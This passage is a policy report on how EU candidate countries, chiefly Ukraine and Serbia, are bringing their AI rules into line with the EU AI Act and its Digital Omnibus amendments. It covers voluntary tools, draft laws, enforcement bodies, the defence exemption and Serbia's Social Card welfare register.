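# How EU candidate countries aligned their AI rules with the EU AI Act, 2024–2025

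## What alignment with the AI Act requires of a country outside the EU

A country must bring its laws and institutions into line with EU law before it joins the European Union. Since 1 August 2024 that body of law, called the *acquis*, has included the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 nine countries were official candidates: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Türkiye and Ukraine. Kosovo has applied but is not an official candidate.

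Membership is much closer for some candidates than for others. Negotiators split the acquis into chapters, and the European Commission's *2025 Communication on EU enlargement policy* (2025) showed Montenegro furthest ahead, with all 33 screened chapters open and seven provisionally closed. Montenegro hoped to finish its talks by 2026 and Albania by 2027. Ukraine and Moldova had just completed screening, the technical comparison of their laws with the acquis. Serbia had opened 22 of 35 chapters, but its reforms had slowed markedly, and Georgia's government had suspended its own accession process until 2028. In November 2026 the Commission proposed accession roadmaps for Albania, Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine, as The New Union Post reported in *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). The AI Act may therefore be domestic law in Montenegro within a few years, while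 for Türkiye, whose talks have stood still since 2018, it is mainly the law of a large export market.

### The parts of the Act that candidates borrow

The Act sets duties for uses of AI according to their risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides into four classes. The highest class is prohibited practices, such as social scoring, where an authority or firm rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it. The second is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. The third carries only transparency duties, such as a chatbot maker's duty to let people know they are talking to a machine. The Act adds almost no duties for the fourth class, which includes spam filters.

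Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring or remote biometric identification. It can also be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, if that product must be checked by a third party before sale, as a surgical robot must.

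The main duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it at work. In the European Commission's example, the provider develops a CV-screening tool and the deployer is a bank that uses it to screen applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Deployers that are public bodies, and some that are private firms, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

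Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the requirements through a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43* of the AI Act, providers of all Annex III systems except biometric ones assess their own systems, a procedure the Act calls internal control. A notified body, which is an officially approved independent assessor, is required for biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, and for products covered by sectoral laws that demand one.

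Those standards are technical norms, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard, on quality management. A candidate country can therefore copy the duties today, but hardly any of the technical detail on how firms can meet them.

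The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. Only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office, so a candidate that copied the whole chapter would give its national authority a role that national authorities in the EU do not have.

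For most other matters, each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities, which investigate, issue fines and order systems off the market. It must also appoint a notifying authority, which approves the notified bodies. Each state must also run or share at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which firms develop and test AI products for a limited time before placing them on the market.

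The Act does not cover AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. A drone-vision system built for an army and later sold to a police force for ordinary patrols would therefore lose the exemption for the second use. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, the national security exception is likely to add to the legal uncertainty in an already complex field. Candidate countries that copy the exclusion would face the same uncertainty.

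### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act's rules were to apply in stages up to August 2027. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU institutions split off the AI part and hurried it through to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems before the original date of 2 August 2026. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

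| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models; national authorities; most penalties | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| General application, including transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
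| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus changed some of the Act's rules as well as its dates. It softened the AI literacy duty, so that firms must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. It moved machinery from the Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law, and it gave small mid-cap companies some of the relief that smaller firms already had. It also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of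 AI systems made within the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

A candidate country that faithfully translated the 2024 text now has a law or draft that lacks two bans, imposes a heavier AI literacy duty than the EU's own, and sets deadlines that no longer match the EU's. The EU's text is also still changing, since the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that some high-risk duties can be dropped.

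### What a national copy is for

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it needs no national law to take effect. The Omnibus, also a regulation, ends with the standard formula that it is "directly applicable in all Member States". On the day a country joins the EU, the Act will bind its firms and public bodies as it does those of existing members, unless the accession treaty grants a delay. Courts will have to set aside national AI law where it conflicts with the Act. The country would also have to repeal at least the parts of its law that repeat the Act, even if they match it exactly, because the EU's Court of Justice has not allowed member states since its *Variola* judgment of 1973 to re-enact a regulation in a way that hides its EU origin.

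The strongest reason for a candidate country to write its own AI law before accession is that parts of the Act cannot work without national measures. Each member state must name its authorities, give them staff and powers, and set its own rules on penalties. A candidate country can do all of this before it joins, and the work carries over after accession. Inspectors who have spent years reviewing technical documentation under the national law will not need to relearn how to do it when the Act replaces that law.

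A national law copied from the AI Act also protects people before their country joins the EU. Someone in Skopje whom an algorithm rejects for a job there has no rights under the AI Act until North Macedonia joins.

Firms also gain practice, which may matter more than expected to those that sell only at home. The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit reached the Union market. If Albania joined after December 2027, a hiring tool sold only in Tirana before accession would never have been on the Union market, so on a literal reading it would not be exempt unless the accession treaty provided for it.

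Copying the AI Act into national law does not give a country access to the EU market or give its authority a vote on the board where member states coordinate enforcement. The copy also goes out of date each time the EU amends the Act, as it did within two years of the Act's entry into force. Copying early gives a country experience with the rules but means rewriting its law later, and Ukraine chose to delay its law instead.

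### A hiring tool from outside the EU

The AI Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A firm in Chișinău that sells software for ranking job applicants to a bank in Vienna is therefore covered, even though Moldova is not in the EU. The Act would still apply if the firm kept the software in Chișinău and emailed the rankings to Vienna. To prevent such circumvention, *Recital 22* of the Act extends it to providers and deployers abroad when they intend the output for use in the EU.

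Some of the Act already binds the firm. If its product read the emotions of the bank's employees from their faces, the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces would apply today, except for medical or safety uses. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027. The firm will then need the risk management, documentation and oversight features described above, an entry in the EU's database and, under Article 22 of the Act, an authorised representative located in the Union with a written mandate. If the firm sells the tool in the EU before that date, these duties apply only once it significantly changes the design, though most software firms change their products before long.

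Hiring tools go through internal control, so the firm assesses its own product and needs no outside certificate to sell it in Vienna. A certificate from a Moldovan authority could not replace that assessment.

Some products, such as certain medical devices that contain AI, must be assessed by a notified body. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, assessors from a country outside the EU can do this work only if the EU has an agreement with that country and the assessors meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. A national AI law does not create such an agreement, however closely it follows the Act. Without an agreement, the firm must hire a notified body that the EU recognises.

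A firm that exports AI systems to the EU has to comply with the AI Act whatever its own parliament does. A national law affects firms that sell at home and the people their software ranks.

### How the Commission applies pressure

No court can fine a candidate for failing to copy the AI Act. The Commission works through the negotiations and through money.

AI rules belong to Chapter 10 of the accession talks, on digital transformation and media. Every autumn the Commission publishes an enlargement report on each country and gives the chapter two grades. One rates the country's readiness, from "early stage" through "some level of preparation", "moderately prepared" and "good level of preparation" to "well advanced". The other rates its progress over the past year, regardless of how ready it is, from backsliding and no progress up to very good progress.

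These grades measure AI policy only roughly, and the sentences on AI in each report are better evidence. Chapter 10 also covers telecommunications, digital services and broadcasting, so a country with a good telecoms regulator and no AI law may outscore one with an AI law and a poor regulator. Montenegro provisionally closed the chapter in December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force and before any of its bans or duties applied even inside the EU.

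The Commission can apply stronger pressure through funding. The Growth Plan for the Western Balkans offers up to €6 billion in grants and loans for 2024 to 2027. Each government writes a Reform Agenda, which lists dated reforms and the sum attached to each, and requests payment twice a year. The Commission checks which steps the government has completed and withholds the money for the others. A government that completes a late step within a grace period, normally a year, can still receive the money; after that, it can lose it. Serbia has missed one such deadline.

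Moldova has its own growth plan, worth up to €1.9 billion. The Ukraine Facility, created in 2024 with up to €50 billion, pays out quarterly and ties much of its support to reforms the government listed in its Ukraine Plan. This funding gives a government a reason to act on AI only if its list of reforms includes an AI measure. Türkiye and Georgia have no growth plan, and Bosnia and Herzegovina submitted its Reform Agenda only in September 2025.

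### Four levels of alignment

The Chapter 10 grade gives little information about AI, so a separate four-level scale is useful. A country's level depends on what is in force, not on what its government has announced.

The first level of alignment is a stated aim, such as a national strategy that names the AI Act as its model or a signature on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, a separate treaty on AI and human rights. The second level consists of voluntary tools, such as guidelines, codes of conduct, a sandbox, or a method for assessing a system's effect on rights. Firms can learn from these tools but face no penalty for ignoring them. The legal scholar Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators around the world stopped at ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. A country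 at the second level therefore still lacks the binding rules that distinguish the AI Act.

A country reaches the third level when it has a binding law. A draft does not count, however closely it follows the Act, and a binding rule on a single use of AI counts only for that use. The fourth level requires an authority that enforces the law, with staff, legal powers and some record of using those powers. This is demanding even for member states, whose delays in setting up their authorities are one of the reasons the Omnibus gives for postponing the high-risk rules.

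## Voluntary preparation before a law: Ukraine

Ukraine began preparing for the AI Act before the EU had adopted it. On 6 October 2023 the government presented a roadmap under which firms would first receive tools to prepare, and parliament would then pass a law modelled on the Act. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine called this sequence a "bottom-up" approach.

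The ministry set out its reasoning in June 2024 in the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, a consultation version open to comment for three months. The ministry wrote in the opening pages that the paper "shall not be considered as an analytical document of public policy" under Ukraine's law on law-making. The White Paper therefore bound neither the government nor parliament, and its dates are the ministry's own expectations.

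Planning for the law began later, in July 2025, when the ministry started a partnership under the EU4Digital Facility, a programme supported by the European Commission, to work out how Ukraine would adopt the EU's AI rules. Workshops began on 7 October 2025. According to the ministry's *AI regulation* (2025), more than 150 people took part, from ministries, parliament, the Ombudsman's office, the telecoms regulator, universities, civil society and business. At the end of that month the ministry announced that Ukraine had joined the European AI Board, where only member states can vote.

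### Why the White Paper puts the law second

The White Paper sets out a plan in two stages. During the first, which the ministry expected to last two or three years, firms use voluntary tools and officials learn to assess AI products. The second is a law "analogous to" the AI Act, and this law could take effect in parts. A diagram captioned "A possible implementation timeline" shows a draft law with 20% of the EU regulation in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These percentages illustrate a gradual approach and are not official targets.

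The ministry said the most important risk of legislating early was that AI is new, because it is hard to write lasting rules for a complex technology that keeps changing. Lawmakers also had little experience to draw on. E-commerce laws grew out of older trade rules, but AI laws had no such rules to build on, and the ministry preferred to "learn from other people's mistakes".

The ministry considered the state's capacity to enforce a law equally important. It argued that an authority must be able to order an immediate halt to an unlawful system, because with only a ban and a right to sue, the system could go on harming people until a court ruled. Ukraine would have to create that authority, pay for it and find qualified staff, which the ministry thought "extremely unlikely in times of war". For comparison, it noted that the British government planned to spend £10 million just on preparing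 its existing regulators for AI.

Ukraine's AI industry gave the ministry a reason to eventually copy the EU text. The ministry cites a survey of 219 companies, 125 of which had their headquarters abroad, and took this as a sign that the industry works mainly for foreign markets. A Ukrainian law that differed from the EU's would only give exporters a second set of rules.

The plan excludes defence, in line with the AI Act's military exemption. The ministry refused to restrict military AI by national law while Russia would accept no such limits, and it left the matter to international humanitarian law. The exclusion weakens a complaint in Status' *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026), a Ukrainian business news article in which a specialist argues that the EU wrote its rules for peacetime and ignored the demands of war. The complaint is stronger for mixed uses, since the Act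 would apply if police used a city's cameras both to find saboteurs and to catch thieves.

EU officials had objected to part of this plan before the ministry published it. At a meeting with Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024, they told Ukraine not to leave AI unregulated until accession. They wanted Ukraine to write the Act into national law early and have a supervisory body working by the day it joined. They also would not accept the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which Ukraine has since signed, as a substitute for the Act. But they set no deadlines for individual provisions, and the ministry took this as permission to phase them in.

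### What the voluntary tools ask of a firm

The regulatory sandbox is the most demanding tool. Firms apply, and experts check the products the state selects against the full range of future requirements during development or testing. The ministry planned to favour products with a medium or high impact on human rights, and to give small firms and start-ups some priority. In its first year the sandbox drew 90 applications, and 23 experts audited 15 products, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. Ukraine has no fines like those in the EU AI Act, so firms that join its sandbox gain only free advice. Sandboxes inside the EU offer a stronger incentive, because the authorities cannot fine a participant under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith.

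The method for assessing effects on human rights uses a set of questions to rate a product's impact as low, medium or high. Firms can use it on their own, and the sandbox was to use the ratings to select products. The ministry planned to join the pilot of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for such assessments, and then adapt HUDERIA to Ukrainian conditions. By June 2026 the ministry had held a series of HUDERIA workshops, but its progress summary, as reported by dev.ua, doesn't include the number of completed assessments. Firms face no penalty for skipping the assessment or for making no changes after finding a high impact.

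The ministry had also issued 11 recommendations on the safe use of AI by then. The first sector-specific one covered the media, and later ones covered universities and public servants. Guidance for scientists rules out AI as a co-author, according to the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект ніколи не стане співавтором*. The law firm CMS notes in *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine* that such materials are non-binding. A newsroom can therefore ignore the media guidance without penalty, but ignoring the guidance on personal data is riskier because it explains a data protection law that already binds firms.

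Companies can also make a public promise by signing a code of conduct. The ministry offered to draft one and suggested monitoring it through voluntary reports or quarterly meetings of the signatories. It acknowledged that it had no power to demand reports. A company that breaks its promise risks its reputation only if the breach is discovered. Fourteen companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and Uklon, have since founded an organisation for the ethical use of AI. They are well known, but the survey in the White Paper covered more than fifteen times as many firms.

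The White Paper also proposed a platform for legal advice and labels on which developers would describe their training data and algorithms. Under the proposal, two Ukrainian NGOs would check complaints about large AI platforms and pass on the justified ones for priority treatment. The ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. That figure is a share of the generative AI market, so it doesn't account for systems such as a bank's credit-scoring model or police cameras, which can do more damage to a person's rights than a chatbot.

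### The case for waiting

The strongest argument for delay is the lack of a regulator. The ministry warned that if a law came early, the state could neither trace all the offenders nor fine them, and firms would soon learn to ignore it. But an existing body could take on the role. By June 2026 officials planned to turn the telecoms commission into a single digital regulator and were considering AI as one of its tasks. A small unit in the commission might have enforced a few bans much earlier.

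Ukraine has good reason to postpone some of the rules, because the EU text is unsettled. A Ukrainian copy of the 2024 text would already need amending after the Digital Omnibus. In European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026), a research fellow at the IER, a Kyiv think tank, welcomed the EU's plan to postpone deadlines as a chance to prepare "without haste". He warned that strict early rules could stifle Ukrainian AI firms, but called alignment "a matter of timing, not choice". The bans on prohibited practices did not need to wait, because the Omnibus removed none of them. Since the EU had set no dates for Ukraine to adopt individual provisions, Ukraine could have enacted the bans first and left the high-risk duties for later.

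A national law similar to the AI Act would cost firms that export to the EU little extra, because the Act already binds them. It would mainly burden firms that sell only in Ukraine, and these are the firms whose systems affect people there. This weakens the argument against regulating a young industry.

Until Ukraine adopts an AI law, people harmed by AI systems have few remedies. If a bank in Lviv uses an algorithm that wrongly rejects a loan applicant, Ukraine's data protection law gives her some protection from automated decisions with legal consequences. But no AI law requires the bank's supplier to test the training data for bias, keep technical documentation or build in human oversight, and no AI authority can take the system off the market. The ministry wrote that a ban enforced only through the courts is not effective in the digital sector, yet its interim arrangement relies on the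 courts and contains no ban. It also conceded that recommendations are no alternative to binding rules, and that it had no better tool for the time being. In a Kantar survey the ministry cites, 45% of Ukrainians wanted an AI law and 14% opposed one.

The state also uses AI heavily, and public bodies do not lose customers when they break a code of conduct. In May 2026 the government launched an AI agent in Diia, its app for public services. Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reports that about three million people used it in the first month to obtain official extracts or pay fines. The AI Act would impose mainly transparency duties on tasks like these. If the agent began to decide who qualifies for benefits, the Act would treat it as a high-risk system, and Ukraine has no equivalent rule.

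The case for waiting therefore justifies a late start for the high-risk duties, but not three years without any binding rule on AI.

### The timetable and the draft law

The ministry's page *Regulation* lists the roadmap's dates. Ukraine has largely met the dates for the voluntary tools but not the date for the law.

| Step | Planned | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper | draft 2023–2024, consultation and publication 2024–2025 | consultation version published in June 2024 |
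| Recommendations | general 2023–2024, sectoral 2024–2026 | 11 by June |
| Human rights method | pilot 2023–2024, adaptation 2024–2026 | series of workshops held by June |
| Sandbox | preparation 2023–2025, launch 2025–2026 | 90 applications in the first year |
| Codes of conduct | 2023–2026 | 14 companies in an ethics organisation |
| National law modelled on the AI Act | 2023–2026 | working group first met in June |

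Ukraine pushed back its target date for the law, then brought it partly forward. In October 2025 the ministry spoke of adopting the EU's standards in legislation by 2030. In March 2026 the Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for accession, which include alignment on AI. On 1 April the government approved a National Programme for adapting Ukrainian law to the acquis, with a separate AI law due in December 2028. The working group on the bill, set up under parliament's digital committee, has more than 100 members, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The ministry wants the group to write the bill during 2026.

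Members of parliament disagreed about the law at a meeting of the Verkhovna Rada Committee on Digital Transformation on 30 June 2026, when Deputy Prime Minister Taras Kachka presented the programme (*Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації*, 2026). Kira Rudyk wanted a law that would spare Ukrainian firms the limits of the AI Act, which she said many European countries now find excessive. Viktoriia Podhorna feared that a law passed in 2028 would already be out of date. She thought Ukraine should change its rules in step with the EU and perhaps go further, for instance to help people who lose their jobs to AI.

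Kachka told Rudyk that Ukraine must meet the EU's rules as fully as possible and should not wait for the EU to relax them, since it would probably just replace some rules with others. He later suggested that Ukraine could have its own model as long as it fitted the EU's "socket", though that freedom would last only until accession.

An official at the same meeting said that parliament could pass a law before 2028, but the government had tied the deadline to the launch of the institution, which must first hire and train its staff. Volodymyr Ariev, another member, wanted to create the single digital regulator first so that the state would not set up several bodies and merge them later. Kachka was open to the idea and noted that the EU does not require a single regulator.

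While the law is pending, the government is drafting an AI strategy to 2030. The ministry held a public consultation on it from 15 to 30 June 2026, according to its report, *Звіт про результати публічного громадського обговорення проекту розпорядження Кабінету Міністрів України* (2026). The first goal in the draft action plan, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту*, is to speed up the use of AI. The ministry wants more than 500 firms to assess their readiness for AI with an online tool by December 2027. Binding rules for medical AI may come separately. The health ministry has proposed requirements that depend on the level of risk and a ban on systems with unacceptable risk, according to JurLiga's *Використання ШІ в медицині планують врегулювати на законодавчому рівні*.

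In September 2026, the ministry and the IT Ukraine Association were still discussing how to draft the legislation (*Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2026). Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the ministry's AI centre, repeated the earlier plan: help companies adapt first, "and only then do we adopt legislation". Ukraine thus remains at the second level of alignment, with voluntary tools and no AI law.

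The Commission's grades barely reflect this gap. In its 2025 report, the Commission placed Ukraine "between moderate and good level of preparation" in digital transformation, as UNITED24 Media reported, and in its 2026 package it noted further progress. Both assessments cover far more than AI. Kachka told the committee that the EU rates digital rules among Ukraine's best areas, and that Ukraine has no legislation at all only where the EU's own acts are very new.

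The accession benchmarks for Chapter 10 require Ukraine to have aligned its law on AI, among other subjects, and to have the administrative capacity to enforce it. Kachka considered it one of the chapters Ukraine could close fastest. By November 2026 Ukraine had closed no chapters, but it could close at least seven in 2027, according to h.ua's *Єврокомісія включила Україну до четвірки лідерів євроінтеграції* (2026). Chapter 10 can hardly be one of them if the AI law arrives in December 2028, unless the Commission accepts less than the benchmark requires. Kachka considered membership in 2030 realistic. On that schedule, the regulator would have one to two years to enforce Ukraine's own law before it had to enforce the EU's.

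## A national law modelled on the Act: Serbia

The Serbian government promised the EU a binding AI law by the end of 2025, three years before the date Ukraine later set for its own. Almost a year after that deadline, Serbia has a detailed draft but has not enacted it.

### Two strategies and two deadlines

Serbia's first AI strategy, from 2019, contained no plan for an AI law. The condensed English version, the Government of Serbia's *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Republic of Serbia* (2021), lists the objectives as education, research, business growth, better public services, and ethical and safe use. The government planned mostly soft measures: ethics guidelines, a certificate for AI products, sandboxes and a review of existing law. Its firmest legal target was to amend the anti-discrimination law by the end of 2025 to cover discrimination by machine-learning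 systems.

The ethics guidelines followed in 2023. NALED, an alliance of Serbian companies, municipalities and civic groups, says in *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, its overview of the planned law, that they were not enough to prevent or punish misuse. Ukraine's ministry had conceded the same point but still put the law second.

On 10 January 2025 the Serbian government adopted a second AI strategy, for 2025–2030. Its general aim is to keep developing AI in line with global trends, and the government called it a starting point for other AI laws and plans, according to Tanjug's *Serbian gov't adopts 2025-2030 AI development strategy* (2025). Unlike the 2019 strategy, it sets a date for an AI law. The law should be in force by the end of 2027, according to the law professor Šokinjov in *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije*.

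The government's Reform Agenda of October 2024, which lists reforms tied to EU money, had already set an earlier deadline of 31 December 2025 for adopting the law. Parliament could meet both dates only by passing the law and then delaying its start by up to two years, but the current text would take effect eight days after publication. The strategy's date now looks more realistic.

### A text without official status

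The Ministry of Science, Technological Development and Innovation began work on the law in 2024 and planned to finish by mid-2025. The fullest account of what followed is the *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) by the National Convention on the European Union (NCEU), the umbrella platform for Serbian civil society groups that follow the accession process. The report dates the decision creating the working group to 28 August 2024 but the announced first meeting to 31 May, so either the group met before it formally existed or one of the dates is wrong.

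The group grew to 45 members. Only two represented civil society: NALED, which also speaks for business, and the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights organisation. The ministry issued no open call for members and published no analysis. After parliament elected a new government in April 2025, the group stopped working.

On 1 December 2025, thirty days before the deadline, officials announced that they were starting again. In January 2026 NALED and Partners Serbia, a civil society organisation, were invited to join a new group. The NCEU had still found no public confirmation that the group existed when it completed its report in May. By June the ministry had set up the group, and a text was circulating. Speakers at a presentation that month thought Serbia could have the law by the end of the year, according to Dan's *Srbija bi do kraja godine mogla dobiti prvi zakon o AI* (2026).

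Whether this text counts as a "draft" depends on the definition. In Serbia, a ministry publishes an official draft, opens it to public debate for at least 20 days, and reports on the comments. The government then sends a proposal to the National Assembly. A working version has no official status. It circulates among the group's members, and the ministry can rewrite it without explanation.

NALED calls the text a draft but tells readers to treat it as a working version because the group had met only once. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Serbia* likewise mentions no formal draft in public procedure. The sources therefore differ more over what to call the text than over the facts.

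### The working version beside the Act

The working version follows the AI Act's structure closely, as NALED's overview shows. Its details could still change.

| Point | AI Act | Serbian working version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | four | the same four |
| Bans | eight, plus two since 2 December 2026 | the original eight |
| High-risk uses | eight areas in Annex III, plus certain products | similar areas, with health care added as its own |
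| Register | EU database for most Annex III systems | national register, which also covers general-purpose models |
| Sandbox | at least one per member state, alone or shared | run by the AI Agency in the State Data Centre |
| Authority | national authorities, with the Commission for general-purpose models | AI Agency, alongside several inspectorates |
| Highest fine for a banned use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 million dinars, about €17,000 |
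| Military and security | excluded if the use is exclusively military, defence or national security | excluded |
| Time to adapt | high-risk uses in Annex III by 2 December 2027 | 12 months for existing systems |

The law differs most from the EU Act in its fines. A firm that sold a high-risk system without logs, documentation or human oversight would face a fine of at most 1 million dinars (about €8,500), which may be less than the missing documentation would cost. The law's overall ceiling of 2 million dinars probably comes from Serbia's general law on misdemeanours, which usually caps fines for companies at that amount. The Agency's power to withdraw a system from the market or ban it permanently would deter a large company far more than the fines.

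Some duties in the working version go beyond the EU's. Under the AI Act, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but automatic logs for only six months. The working version would make them keep both for ten years. Unlike the Act, it also defines AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks towards a goal, as a separate category.

Outside checks may be stricter too. In NALED's example, a company cannot sell software that controls a city's traffic lights until an accredited laboratory has found no critical safety flaws. Under the AI Act, the provider would normally assess such a system itself. Within a year, Serbia would need laboratories able to do this work. The overview assigns their approval to Serbia's accreditation body in one place and to the AI Agency in another.

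The rules on general-purpose models would be the hardest to enforce. A foreign developer would have to register its model with the Agency before offering it in Serbia, and publish a summary of the training content. A fine of €17,000 gives such a company little reason to comply, and a ban on a popular chatbot would hurt Serbian users as well. The Commission would also take over these powers when Serbia joined the EU, so the Agency would be building expertise it could use only until then.

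The ministry would have only nine months to write the detailed rules, and firms would have to make their existing systems comply three months after that. If parliament passed the law in December 2026, the firms' deadline would fall close to the EU's date for Annex III systems.

### Who would supervise the government?

Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia has made the most detailed criticism of the text. In *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, an analysis Vreme published in October 2026, she says the text almost copies the AI Act's structure but has omissions exactly where Serbia is weakest, in the rule of law, independent institutions and human rights. She also contributed to the NCEU's monitoring of digital reforms, so her criticism is not fully independent of the monitors' findings.

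She objects that the government would appoint the AI Agency's director and approve its budget. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. It does not forbid a government to choose the director, and some EU governments choose the heads of their regulators. The Agency's independence would depend largely on whether ministers could dismiss the director over a decision they disliked. Providers would also report serious incidents to the science ministry rather than to the Agency, giving the government a further role in supervision.

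The ministry's state secretary, Marija Gnjatović, defended the law on other grounds, stressing that it would regulate the risks of AI, not the technology, and that a human would always take the final decision (*Srbija uskoro dobija prvi zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, 2026). In August she promised a special regulator, a register and documentation of high-risk systems' accuracy and effects (*Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji biće usvojen do decembra ove godine*, 2026). An agency close to the government could probably enforce these requirements against a private recruitment firm, but it would find it much harder to halt a ministry's own system.

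Toskić Cvetinović also argues that the text drops the roles the AI Act gives to civil society and academia. She examined those roles earlier in a study for the OSCE mission in Serbia (Toskić Cvetinović (2024), in *Uloga nezavisnih institucija i civilnog društva*). However, the Act's advisory forum and scientific panel work at EU level, and member states need not create national versions. Serbia's text does include an expert council to advise the government. Reserving seats on it for researchers and rights groups would be an easy way to meet part of her objection.

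Her more serious point is that parts of the text lack personal data safeguards that both the AI Act and Serbia's data protection law contain, including for health and welfare data. The government is also amending the data protection law, and the draft amendments would limit people's rights when their data are processed for AI. If both texts pass, people could not rely on either law to make up for the other's weakness. She suspects a coordinated effort to lower protection, though the government may simply want to make AI development easier.

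Business representatives worry about the regulatory burden instead. At a NALED event in June, Neda Trifunović of the start-up Reputeo warned that too much regulation without incentives could slow innovation. NALED's Irena Đorđević Šušić welcomed the sandbox but wanted access to be simple, fast and, where possible, free for start-ups. These concerns apply to the laboratory checks and registration duties, so they are no reason to weaken the Agency's independence. A firm competing for public contracts might well prefer a regulator that ministers cannot direct.

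### The defence exclusion

Toskić Cvetinović considers the exclusion of defence the biggest problem. She argues that the EU exempted defence because it left the field to its member states, so the exemption makes no sense in a national law. She cites media reports of a drone factory in Belgrade, opened in cooperation with Israel, as a reason to regulate AI in defence.

Recital 24 of the AI Act supports part of this argument. It bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security solely to each member state. That reason does not apply to Serbia, whose parliament has full power over the army and the security services. But the recital also gives two reasons that apply to Serbia as much as to the EU: international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force, and security agencies have particular needs.

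The exemption for military AI can therefore work outside the EU, and copying it would not make Serbia's law less aligned. Ukraine excluded military AI because of the war. But copying the clause would leave a gap that would remain after accession, because the AI Act does not cover military systems in member states either. Parliament could fill this gap without applying procedures designed for civilian systems such as recruitment software. For example, it could require the army to test AI systems before use and report purchases to a parliamentary committee.

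The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, while NALED summarises the Serbian exemption as covering "military and security purposes". If the final law is that broad, police could try to claim the exemption for ordinary crime prevention.

### The Social Card

Serbia's Social Card shows how much depends on the AI law's definitions. It is a central register that uses automation to combine data on people who receive or apply for welfare. The law establishing the register took effect in March 2022.

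Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* opens with the case of Bogdan, a father of four who tried to renew his family's social assistance in March 2023. Officials told him he had 90,000 dinars (about €770) in a bank account, but he said he had no account. The welfare office could not give him any details and left him to prove the record wrong.

Estimates of the wider effect vary. According to a legal opinion by Amnesty International (2023), local organisations counted around 22,000 people, more than 10% of beneficiaries, who lost support between February and September 2022. Jelena Jerinić, an opposition MP from the Green-Left Front, put the number at about 44,000, according to the website of Ne davimo Beograd, the movement that became her party in 2023. Neither figure measures how many people lost support wrongly, since some removals were presumably correct. Amnesty's opinion itself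 cites a newspaper headline about welfare paid to the dead.

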